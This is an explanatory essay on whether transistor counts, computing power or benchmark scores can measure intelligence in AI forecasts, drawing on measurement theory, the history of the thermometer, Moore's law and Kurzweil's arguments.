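# Can transistor counts or computing power measure intelligence in forecasts of AI?

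## How forecasts use hardware and test scores to stand for intelligence

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will reach a given level of ability, usually human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). This means a system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. No instrument measures a machine's intelligence directly, so forecasters plot things they can count, such as the transistors on a chip, the calculations a computer performs, or the score a system gets on a test. They then extend the curve to estimate a date.

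These forecasts use a countable quantity, such as a transistor count, as a proxy for a target, which is general intelligence or a certain level of it. The rule that converts a value of the proxy into a value of the target is called a mapping. A proxy can help predict its target even if it does not measure it. For example, someone at a window can decide whether to take a coat by counting open umbrellas, although the count does not measure rainfall. A mapping good enough for prediction need not be an isomorphism, a one-to-one match that preserves every relation between values.

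Forecasters use proxies partly because they have few alternatives. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda for the field, found no metric for progress toward targets as broad as machine intelligence in general, and suggested that vague targets may explain why most past forecasts did badly. Hardware seems easier to forecast. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy reasoned in 2016 that it is easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in twenty years than which kind of computer will supply it, because economic incentives favour the capability over any one design.

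### What forecasters count

A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch. A modern chip holds billions of them, in circuits that do arithmetic and store data. A transistor count describes a machine's parts rather than the work it does, so engineers also count floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. One such step is a FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of steps per second. A total in FLOP is like a distance, and a rate in FLOP/s is like a speed. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for ten million seconds, about 116 days, performs 10²² FLOP. The units are easy to mix up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND, has a footnote that describes training compute as the number of operations per second, when it is the total number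 of operations.

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Inference compute is the number of operations the finished model uses each time it answers a question or carries out a task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for which testers already know the desired outputs, with a rule for scoring the system's answers. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) credits benchmarks with much of the progress in AI, because they are cheap to run and the same for everyone.

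### A trend, a threshold and a date

Most hardware-based forecasts extend a trend in a proxy for intelligence until it reaches a threshold, the value that the forecaster takes to equal human-level intelligence. The forecast date is when the trend reaches that threshold. In the versions that Sarma and colleagues review, the threshold is typically an estimate of the human brain's computing capacity.

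Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the start of 2026 a million dollars buys a machine that runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, that this figure doubles every two years, and that a forecaster puts human-level intelligence at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The machine has to become 100 times faster. The wait follows from a short formula:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

Here that is 2 × log₂(100), or 13.3 years, which gives a date in 2039. If the threshold is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by 6.6 years, to the end of 2045 if the true figure is 10²⁰ or to 2032 if it is 10¹⁸. The shift is the same in both directions because an exponential trend always takes the same time to cover a factor of ten.

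Real thresholds are less certain than the one in the example. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's capacity vary by several factors of ten, and a threshold uncertain by a factor of 1,000 would spread the example's date over twenty years. A steeper trend narrows the spread. According to the same review, the training compute of leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the date by less than a year and a half. A forecast can therefore get the date nearly right with a badly wrong threshold, so an accurate date would be weak evidence for the forecast's mapping from computing power to intelligence.

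Forecasters also assume that AI will arrive at some threshold of computing power and that they have found it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) makes this point about forecasts that use Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. An expert says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain power, then uses Moore's law to estimate the year. Evidence for Moore's law does not show that this much power is enough for AI. That remains the expert's opinion, and anyone who accepts the date has to accept the opinion too.

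Armstrong and colleagues had reason to be cautious about such opinions. They examined 95 dated predictions of AI made between 1950 and 2012 and found that more than a third placed its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts showed the same pattern. People who forecast AI get almost no feedback to correct them. The same paper distinguishes "grind", where steady work and resources will reach the goal, from "insight", which requires a new idea. Chip-making is grind, and the efforts of many engineers average out into a fairly smooth curve. The paper's example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics at the time. Most forecasts from Moore's law assume that grind is enough once the hardware exists. If that is wrong, a smooth hardware curve is of very little use for predicting when AI will arrive.

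### From transistors to intelligence

Using transistor counts to stand for intelligence relies on five separate empirical claims, and evidence for one does not support the others. The first is that more transistors give more operations per second. The second is that more operations per second allow more training compute. The third is that more training compute lowers a model's prediction error, which is how far off its guesses are, for instance about the next word of a text. The fourth is that lower prediction error raises benchmark scores, and the fifth is that higher benchmark scores indicate more general intelligence.

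A long record supports the link between transistor counts and operations per second. Transistor counts double roughly every two years. That rate leaves out changes in speed, but *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) finds that FLOP/s per dollar has grown at roughly the same rate.

Training compute depends on money and time as well as on how many operations per second a chip can perform. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade, while one that grows fivefold every year grows almost ten-million-fold. Better chips at the Moore's-law rate therefore account for only a small part of the growth in the largest training runs, and transistor counts alone would not reveal most of it. Developers must have supplied most of the rest in other ways, such as buying more chips and running them for longer.

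Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas in which each doubling of an input cuts the error by a steady fraction, link training compute to prediction error. There is less evidence for the links after that. Sarma and colleagues call it "unclear" how prediction error and benchmark scores, which researchers can measure, relate to general intelligence.

Chess shows that ability does not necessarily grow as fast as computing power. The standard measure of players' strength is the Elo rating, and a player rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, plots the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onward and finds a nearly straight line over more than thirty years, while computing capacity grew exponentially. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites similar results for Go, protein folding, weather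 prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The chess line is straight partly because equal steps on the Elo scale represent equal multiples of the odds of winning, so it does not prove that progress was slow in every sense. But it does show that the number of operations a computer performs cannot be used directly as a measure of playing strength on the Elo scale.

Thorstad also shows what follows if someone skips the intermediate links and assumes that intelligence rises in proportion to transistor counts. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Without calling this claim meaningless, Thorstad argues that anyone who asserts it must first say which notion of intelligence makes it true.

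### What counts as general intelligence

Researchers have several such notions. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is any setting that a computer could simulate and that sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions: a coin-guessing game, a maze, chess. Their formal measure is a weighted sum of the agent's performance over all of them:

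Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of less than a billionth.

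No program can calculate K in general, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the formula as a theoretical definition that cannot score real systems directly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the formula's wide range of environments but rejects its use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, to set the weights. The choice of weights matters because different weights can rank the same agents in a different order.

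Chollet starts from learning. On this definition intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and each task contributes, schematically:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the solution required by the test departs from the simplest one that would have worked in training. The definition divides by priors and experience because a developer with unlimited data can give a system almost any level of skill without making it better at learning. Skill is good evidence of intelligence in people, because a person who plays chess well must have learned it with general abilities, but a chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers. Chollet presents the definition as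 useful, not as the only valid one.

Chollet's formula does not include computing power, and he mentions computational efficiency only as a possible addition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes the comparison of learning efficiency as assuming unlimited data and computing resources, which excludes hardware from the comparison. A forecaster who uses training compute to stand for intelligence in this sense would have to show that more compute helps systems learn more from the same information, not just that it helps them do more.

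The definition closest to everyday concerns, which Open Philanthropy adopted from earlier survey work, is a system that matches or beats an ordinary person in most professions. This is easier to test than the other two definitions, at least in principle, though someone still has to decide which professions count and how many make "most".

These definitions can rank the same systems differently. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with a very simple learning program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. The learning program scores higher under their definition because it gains a little in many simple environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. Deep Blue would rank higher if chess were the only test. The occupational definition does not distinguish between them, because neither could hold most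 jobs. Legg and Hutter also ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. An employer would pick the adult, but someone who values fast learning might well pick the child.

Language models raise a similar problem, because different tests can rank them differently. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists the scores that developers reported for the leading models of December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 37.5% to 25.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Opus led by 37.6% to 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning that is closer to Chollet's idea because it is designed to resist memorisation. Neither test defines intelligence, and a forecaster would have needed to choose a definition before naming the more intelligent model.

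If forecasts used an occupational measure of intelligence, the ranking of AI models would still depend on which jobs counted for more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 53.9% to 41.4% on business workflows but lost to it by 61.2% to 65.5% on software engineering.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) uses five families of AGI definition to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on task performance support the claim. Aguilera Briones concludes that rival definitions of AGI describe different quantities, rather than giving competing estimates of the same one. One person did the scoring, using evidence from 2024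 and 2025, so individual verdicts may be out of date, but newer evidence would not make the definitions measure the same thing.

The forecast date also depends on the choice of target. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and on labour being fully automated by 2116. Part of this 69-year gap is a framing effect, since the two descriptions are close in meaning. In the invented example above, the hardware threshold would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten billion to move the date that far.

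## What it takes for one quantity to measure another

A forecaster who has settled on one definition of intelligence and can say which of any two AI systems has more of it still needs a number for each system to draw a curve. These numbers have to relate to one another as the systems' levels of intelligence do. Measurement theory studies when such numbers exist. Its standard treatise is *Foundations of Measurement*, whose first volume Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky published in 1971.

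### Matching objects to numbers

Length is the easiest case. Anyone can rank a pile of rods without a ruler, by laying them side by side and seeing which stick out. If longer rods then get larger numbers, the order of the numbers mirrors the order of the rods. Rods also join end to end, and with a suitable choice of numbers the joined rod's number is the sum of the other two. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, write a ≿ b for "a is at least as long as b", a ∘ b for the joined rod, and f for the rule that assigns the numbers:

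f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a ≿ b

f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b)

A mapping that preserves relations in this way is a homomorphism. It can assign the same number to different objects, as when two rods are both 30 centimetres long. An isomorphism must also be one-to-one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the 1971 treatise requires only a homomorphism, which is enough for most measurement.

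*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the definition to AI. The objects are AI systems, and the relation among them is "is at least as capable as". Measurement theorists usually start from such a relation and look for numbers that match it. A forecaster with a proxy already has the numbers, in transistors or FLOP, and has to show that they match the relation. This could be called the proxy's isomorphism problem, although a homomorphism would be enough to solve it.

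Numbers can represent the relation "at least as capable as" only if it is connected and transitive. Connected means that for any two systems, at least one is at least as capable as the other. Transitive means that if X is at least as capable as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as capable as Z. Both conditions can fail when several tests are used to compare intelligence. If a system must do at least as well as another on every test to count as at least as capable, then Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can't be ranked, since each scored higher on one of two tests. If winning most of the tests is enough, three systems might finish in the order X, Y, Z on one test, Y, Z, X on another and Z, X, Y on a third. X then beats Y on two of the three tests, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so the relation isn't transitive. A weighted average of the scores avoids both problems, but the order then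 depends on the weights, as it does in Legg and Hutter's formula.

The addition rule is harder still to satisfy. Two chips with a billion transistors each have two billion between them, and operations add up the same way, but nobody has a way of joining two AI systems so that their intelligence adds up. Psychologists met the same objection in the 1930s, when a British committee spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure sensation. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, quotes a member who held that a law relating sensation to its stimulus is meaningless until somebody defines what adding sensations means. Stevens replied that physical addition is only one basis for measurement, and that the kind of scale depends on whether people can rank the objects, compare the differences between them, or compare their ratios.

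### What each scale permits

Stevens sorted scales by how freely someone can change the numbers without losing information. Each scale in the table also permits the claims in the rows above it.

| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Example | Claim about AI that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals, by which one scratches which | "This model is smarter than that one" |
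| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Degrees Celsius, calendar dates | "AI is improving faster than it was" |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, temperature in kelvins | "This model is twice as intelligent" |

Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, test such claims for what they call meaningfulness. A claim is meaningful if its truth does not depend on which permitted version of the scale someone uses. When the temperature rises from 10°C to 20°C, the number doubles in Celsius but increases by 36% in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68, so "twice as hot" fails the test. In kelvins, which start from a true zero, the rise is about 3.5%.

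An ordinal scale also can't show whether progress is speeding up. If three successive models score 10, 20 and 28, the gains are 10 and then 8, so progress seems to be slowing. Squaring the scores keeps the models in the same order but gives 100, 400 and 784, with gains of 300 and then 384, so progress seems to be speeding up. If the scores only rank the models, neither description is more correct than the other. Some indexes that combine many AI benchmarks have this problem, because the spacing between their scores depends partly on the formula used to combine the results.

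Human intelligence tests probably belong near the bottom of the table. Stevens thought that intelligence was usefully assessed on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and Pedersen and colleagues call IQ "at best an ordinal index of intelligence". Luce and Suppes leave ability testing out of their account because, they say, testers count correct answers and fit the counts to a bell curve without stating any conditions that would justify the numbers. The tests can still be useful. Stevens conceded that psychologists who average ordinal scores break the rules but often get fruitful results.

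A proxy can have a higher type of measurement scale than its target. FLOP form a ratio scale, so we can say that one model used twice as much training compute as another, but this doesn't support saying that it is twice as intelligent. Pedersen and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined memory experiment, in which people learn a list of words well or badly and try to recall it after a short or a long delay. The longer delay lowers the recall rate by 0.30 among those who learned badly and by 0.16 among those who learned well. Although the recall rates fell by different amounts, memory strength may have fallen equally in both groups if the curve that links strength to recall is steeper in one place than in another.

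### Four imaginary systems

The next table lists the training compute of four invented systems and their ability scores from a hypothetical instrument that measures ability perfectly on an interval scale.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Ability, first case | Ability, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²² | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10²³ | 40 | 40 |
| C | 10²⁴ | 50 | 50 |
| D | 10²⁵ | 53 | 45 |

In the first case, compute preserves the order of ability, so anyone who knows the compute can rank the systems correctly. But it doesn't preserve the spacing. Each system has ten times the compute of the one before, while the gains in ability are 30, 10 and 3. The mismatch is worse in raw FLOP, where the step from C to D is a hundred times as large as the step from A to B but brings a tenth of the gain. A forecaster who knows the curve linking compute to ability can still convert one into the other.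 Without that curve, a forecaster can't tell from the order alone how much ability 10²⁶ FLOP would bring.

In the second case D scores 45, perhaps because its developers trained it on poor data. D has ten times the compute of C but less ability, so even the order of the systems by compute no longer matches their order by ability. Compute still predicts ability fairly well. The correlation between ability and the logarithm of compute, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, is 0.83, compared with 0.91 in the first case.

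### Four claims about a proxy

People who plot a proxy for intelligence may be making any of four claims, and different evidence would refute each of them.

The strongest claim is that the proxy *is* intelligence. Changing one while the other stays the same would refute it. A computer has as many transistors when it runs a screensaver as when it runs a chess program, so its transistor count cannot be its intelligence. Even a perfect correlation would not make two quantities the same. Pedersen and colleagues describe stacks of identical blocks, whose height and mass increase in exact proportion, though a ruler and a balance measure different things. Comparing a stack of lead blocks with an equally tall stack of wooden ones would show the difference. Testing the more cautious-sounding claim that intelligence is *proportional* to the proxy requires a ratio scale of intelligence.

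A weaker claim is that the proxy ranks systems in the same order as intelligence does. A single reversed pair refutes this if the reversal is larger than the measurement error, and system D provides such a pair. Read strictly, the definition of a homomorphism also rules out two equally able systems with different amounts of compute. Defenders can instead claim only that more compute gives more ability when the data and training methods stay the same. System D would not refute this narrower claim, but the claim is less useful for forecasting because data and methods will change.

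The claim that a proxy predicts intelligence statistically is weaker still, and one exception does not refute it. It fails if forecasts made with the proxy are no more accurate than forecasts made without it, when both are tested on systems that weren't used to fit the curve. That comparison matters because any two things that rise over time will correlate. For example, the number of episodes of a long-running soap opera has risen alongside the ability of AI systems for decades. Pedersen and colleagues joke that the number of Beach Boys records someone has bought would predict arthritis, since both go with age, but there is no "Beach-Boy-Health Index". Such a correlation can be useful for prediction as long as its cause lasts, but it would mislead anyone who used it to decide how to prevent arthritis.

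A threshold claim is that a certain amount of the proxy is necessary or sufficient for a given level of intelligence. It can be true even if the proxy does not rank systems in order of intelligence. A car needs some fuel to finish a race, but the car with the most fuel does not necessarily win. The amount is not necessary if any system reaches the level with less, and not sufficient if any system with that amount falls short. In the second case, for example, D shows that 10²⁴ FLOP is not sufficient for an ability of 50. Forecasters usually mean something looser, that the amount is enough *given the right program*. No single failure can refute that, because the right program may not exist yet. The hardware forecasts that Armstrong and colleagues criticised rest on a claim of this kind, which helps to explain why missed dates have done little to settle whether it is true.

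The invented table made most of these tests easy by supplying the ability scores. In real life those columns are missing.

### The thermometer problem

The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang described the general form of this difficulty in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), using the history of the thermometer. He calls it the problem of nomic measurement, meaning measurement that depends on a law. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives it in four steps:

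1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We cannot observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y.
4. To test that law we would need values of both X and Y, and we have no values of X until we trust the law.

The steps describe the forecaster's position if X is intelligence and Y is training compute. To check a mapping from compute to intelligence, the forecaster needs an independent measurement of intelligence, and none exists. A forecaster who adjusts the proxy until it tracks performance risks the same circular reasoning. This is a danger for "effective compute", which is training compute corrected for better algorithms.

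Thermometer makers at first had no common scale. The NYU notes quote the astronomer Edmond Halley complaining in 1693 that each workman kept private standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". Fixed points helped, because if every maker marks 0 at melting ice and 100 at boiling water, all thermometers agree at those two points. But they can still disagree at other temperatures. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. Water is also unusable because it shrinks as it warms from 0°C to about 4°C, so its volume does not even preserve the order of temperatures over that range.

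The physicist Ernst Mach later argued that no fact settles which fluid expands evenly until people agree on a standard, because "equal steps of temperature" has no definite meaning before then. In AI, anyone can similarly declare that intelligence is whatever a chosen test measures. That declaration cannot be wrong, but it gives nobody a reason to care about the score. Treating the standard as a matter of agreement also fits the history of thermometry poorly, since scientists kept replacing their standards with ones they had evidence to prefer.

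Jean-André De Luc tried to find the true temperature in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water. On his scale, which ran to 80, equal amounts of water at 0 and 80 degrees should give 40, so the best thermometer is the one that reads closest to 40 in the mixture. He found that at a calculated 40 degrees mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, and he concluded that nature had made mercury for thermometers. His calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. They couldn't have settled the disagreement without a thermometer they already trusted.

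### How thermometry got out

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers by checking whether those of one type agreed with each other, which required no true temperatures and almost no theory. Mercury thermometers disagreed when they were made of different glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C. The test assumes only that a real property has a single value in a given situation. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* treats this kind of agreement as a minimal condition for calling something a measurable quantity.

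Checking whether instruments agree can rule out a bad one, but it cannot prove that a good one is correct. Regnault did not show that air expands evenly with temperature, and a thermometer filled with a different gas drifted almost 3°C away from his air thermometer. If two types of thermometer had each been perfectly consistent but had disagreed with each other, his test could not have chosen between them. An imperfect instrument can still help to build a better one. Regnault used a mercury thermometer to correct for the air in his air thermometer's thin connecting tubes. This worked because the amount of air was small and because mercury and air agreed well enough at the temperatures involved.

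Chang calls this pattern epistemic iteration. Each stage starts from the standard it inherited and then corrects it. People began with the feeling of hot and cold, which was good enough to show that early instruments worked, and later trusted the instruments over the feeling when the two differed. Looser agreement between methods was also useful. The potter Josiah Wedgwood judged the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and gave some temperatures that were far too high. According to the NYU notes, Chang thought that each rival method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

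Theory came last, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed in 1848 to define temperature by the work an ideal heat engine can extract from heat, instead of by the expansion of any particular substance. In the later version of his scale, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat the engine takes in at one to the heat it gives off at the other. That definition made ratios of temperature meaningful, and physicists used the theory to calculate small corrections to the readings of real gas thermometers.

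### Whether intelligence could follow

The case for hope starts with thermometry, which looked just as circular in its early days. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, a paper on behavioural science, argues that circularity at that stage can be productive, because the concept and the instrument improve together. AI researchers also have an advantage over psychologists, because they can copy a model, reset it and run it on the same task a thousand times.

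Measurement can still be possible without an addition rule. The 1971 treatise describes a method called conjoint measurement, which builds interval scales for two quantities from their combined effect on a third. For AI, the two might be a system's ability and a task's difficulty, and their combined effect the rate of success. The method works only if the data pass certain checks. For example, systems must rank in the same order at every level of difficulty. If P beats Q on easy tasks and Q beats P on hard ones, no single ability score fits both results. The psychologist Joel Michell accuses testers of assuming that mental traits are quantities without seriously checking. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that fitting some modern statistical models to test answers does check this, because the data can fail to fit. If they are right, researchers can find out whether a given set of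 tests yields an interval scale. It would still be a scale of success at those tests, and its link to general intelligence would need separate evidence.

*Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests fixed points based on speed and accuracy in tasks where a system has to discover a hidden rule from the results of its own actions. It is hard to show that such points stay fixed. Pure water at a given pressure boils at nearly the same temperature whichever thermometer is used, as long as experimenters control how they heat it. But a hidden rule that is hard for people may be easy for a language model, or vice versa, so the same task could mark different levels for different kinds of solver.

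Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, gives reasons to expect intelligence to be harder to measure than temperature. Intelligence involves several abilities at once, and its effects vary with context. People also lack a shared perception of intelligence like the one early thermometry relied on, when anybody could put a hand in the water and agree that it was warm. Perrier adds that AI systems change with further training, so a second measurement may differ from the first because the system has changed. Some philosophers hold that no single scale can capture concepts such as poverty without losing part of their meaning. General intelligence may be another such concept, in which case the right result would be a profile of several scores.

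The most serious difference is that tests of AI can rank the same models in different orders. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave readings several degrees apart for the same bath, but they agreed about which of two baths was warmer, so scientists could correct the spacing of the scales later. AI tests disagree about order less often when the gap between models is large, and almost any test would put a leading model of 2026 above one from 2019. So a rough order already exists over long stretches of progress, which is about as much as the sense of touch gave the first thermometer makers. That is enough to call one model "smarter" than another in clear cases, but not to say that AI is "improving faster" or that one model is "twice as intelligent".

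Some researchers hope to go straight to a theory of intelligence. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) defines intelligence by how much a system raises the probability of outcomes that its surroundings allow but that would rarely happen if it did nothing. This definition puts passive matter, simple controllers, language models and people on one universal scale. But Thomson could compare his theoretical scale with gas thermometers that already agreed with one another to a fraction of a degree. Researchers have no instruments of that quality for checking a theory of intelligence, so at present they would have trouble saying which readings should count against Chattopadhyay's scale.

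## Transistor counts and Moore's law

Many forecasts of AI start from Moore's law, although Gordon Moore's own claims were about making chips.

### What Moore claimed

In 1965 Moore was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components, such as transistors and resistors, a chip should hold to make each one as cheap as possible. A fuller chip spreads the cost of silicon and packaging over more components, but beyond some point too many chips are faulty. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been roughly doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he made these predictions by drawing a line through five data points.

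Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) found that the doubling had held. The most complex chips had about 65,000 times as many components as in 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, together a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in design, such as wasting less of the chip's surface. He thought cleverness could contribute only another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.

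The Computer History Museum calls Moore's prediction self-fulfilling, because chip makers adopted it as a target. Neither of his papers forecasts machine intelligence. The 1965 paper predicts home computers, electronic watches and automatic controls for cars.

### Kurzweil's argument

The inventor Ray Kurzweil connected Moore's law to intelligence. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that computing speed per dollar was the best quantity to track, because transistor counts leave out improvements in computer design. He plotted this measure for 49 machines from across the twentieth century, from electromechanical calculators to computers built with relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. The computing speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years before 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected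 transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and another technology, probably three-dimensional circuits, to take over.

He explained the growth as feedback between V, the speed of computers per dollar, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build them:

V = C₁ × W

rate of growth of W = C₂ × V

C₁ and C₂ are constants. More knowledge gives faster computers, and faster computers add to knowledge more quickly, so both grow exponentially. This result assumes that knowledge grows in direct proportion to computing speed. If each discovery made the next one harder, growth would be slower.

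Kurzweil's case for machine intelligence has five premises:

1. The number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially.
2. Computing speed per dollar grows exponentially too, and will go on doing so after transistors stop shrinking.
3. At a date we can estimate, $1,000 will buy the processing power of a human brain.
4. By roughly that time, people will have the software that intelligence needs, mainly from scanning the brain and copying its methods.
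5. That hardware and software together will produce human-level intelligence, and machines will then go far beyond it.

Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the processing power of a human brain in around 2023, using one of several competing estimates of that power. He called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence.

### When smaller transistors stopped getting faster

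For decades, shrinking transistors made chips faster as well as denser. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

where capacitance is the charge it stores per volt and frequency is how often it switches. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 70% of its former size, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance falls to 70%, and engineers can lower the voltage to 70% and raise the frequency by 40%. Each transistor then uses half as much power, and the chip gives off no more heat per unit of area than before. This pattern is called Dennard scaling. It gives twice the transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, or about 2.8 times the switching capacity for the same power.

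Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that circuits with twice as many transistors also run twice as fast, and that computing power therefore quadruples every two years. That was a fair description of the 1990s, when designers also raised speeds by splitting each instruction into shorter steps. Intel's desktop processors went from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every two years.

The increases then almost stopped. At low voltages, current leaks through transistors even when they are switched off, so engineers could no longer reduce the voltage with each generation. If the voltage stays the same while everything else in the example changes as before, each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and twice as many in the same area produce twice the heat. So chip makers kept adding transistors but held clock speeds down. Another twenty years of doubling would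 have brought desktop processors to nearly 4,000 gigahertz by 2024, when the fastest ran at about 6.

Chips for AI also became faster in other ways. They do thousands of calculations in parallel, which suits neural networks because most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down a thousandfold gain in the speed of the company's AI chips over about ten years. Simpler number formats contributed a factor of 16, instructions that do many calculations at once a factor of 12.5, skipping multiplications by zero a factor of 2, and better manufacturing only a factor of 2.5. These factors aren't fully independent, because transistor counts rose about elevenfold and the new circuits used some of the extra transistors. Even so, a prediction of the chips' speed based on transistor counts would have been too low by a factor of almost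 100.

Some of that gain comes from counting easier operations. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes much less work than multiplying two 32-bit numbers, but each counts as one operation. Neural networks usually still work at the lower precision, while a weather model might not. Performance measured in a single number format therefore grows much more slowly than in Dally's figures, and its growth can stay close to that of transistor counts.

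### One computer, two programs

A screensaver may use little of the chip, so it is fairer to compare a chess program with another program that keeps the same computer equally busy. Suppose the first program plays chess at expert level, while the second performs just as many operations per move but discards the results and picks a legal move at random. The first program wins nearly every game, so neither the transistor count nor the number of operations per second determines how well a computer plays chess. The same is true for broader tests of intelligence, since someone can always write a useless program that keeps the hardware equally busy.

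A defender of transistor counts can reply that they carry information about the upper limit of a machine's intelligence. For a given number of transistors, there is some highest level of ability that any program could reach. Adding transistors to the same design can't lower this limit, because the larger machine can run the old program and leave the new transistors idle.

The limit exists only if the machine must also finish by a deadline, because a slow general-purpose computer with enough memory can run any program that a fast one can, given enough time. The limit therefore depends on speed and memory, and on transistors only because they supply both.

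No one knows how well the best possible program would perform on a given machine, because finding out would mean searching every possible program. Forecasters see only the best program found so far, which may perform far worse. Better ideas can improve programs without new hardware, and new hardware does not always bring progress.

Knowledge and hardware are not fully separate in modern AI, because hardware helps to find good programs as well as run them. Developers train language models instead of programming them by hand, and more computation lets the training search further. But people still have to devise the training process, and a developer who used the same chips to train a model on random text would get a model that produced random text.

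### Whether software keeps up

Several critics have challenged Kurzweil on software. The psychologist Steven Pinker told the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that processing power was not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Kurzweil had already agreed in 2001 that hardware was insufficient, so Pinker's remark counts against people who forecast from hardware trends alone. To rebut Kurzweil, a critic has to show that the software will arrive later than he predicts.

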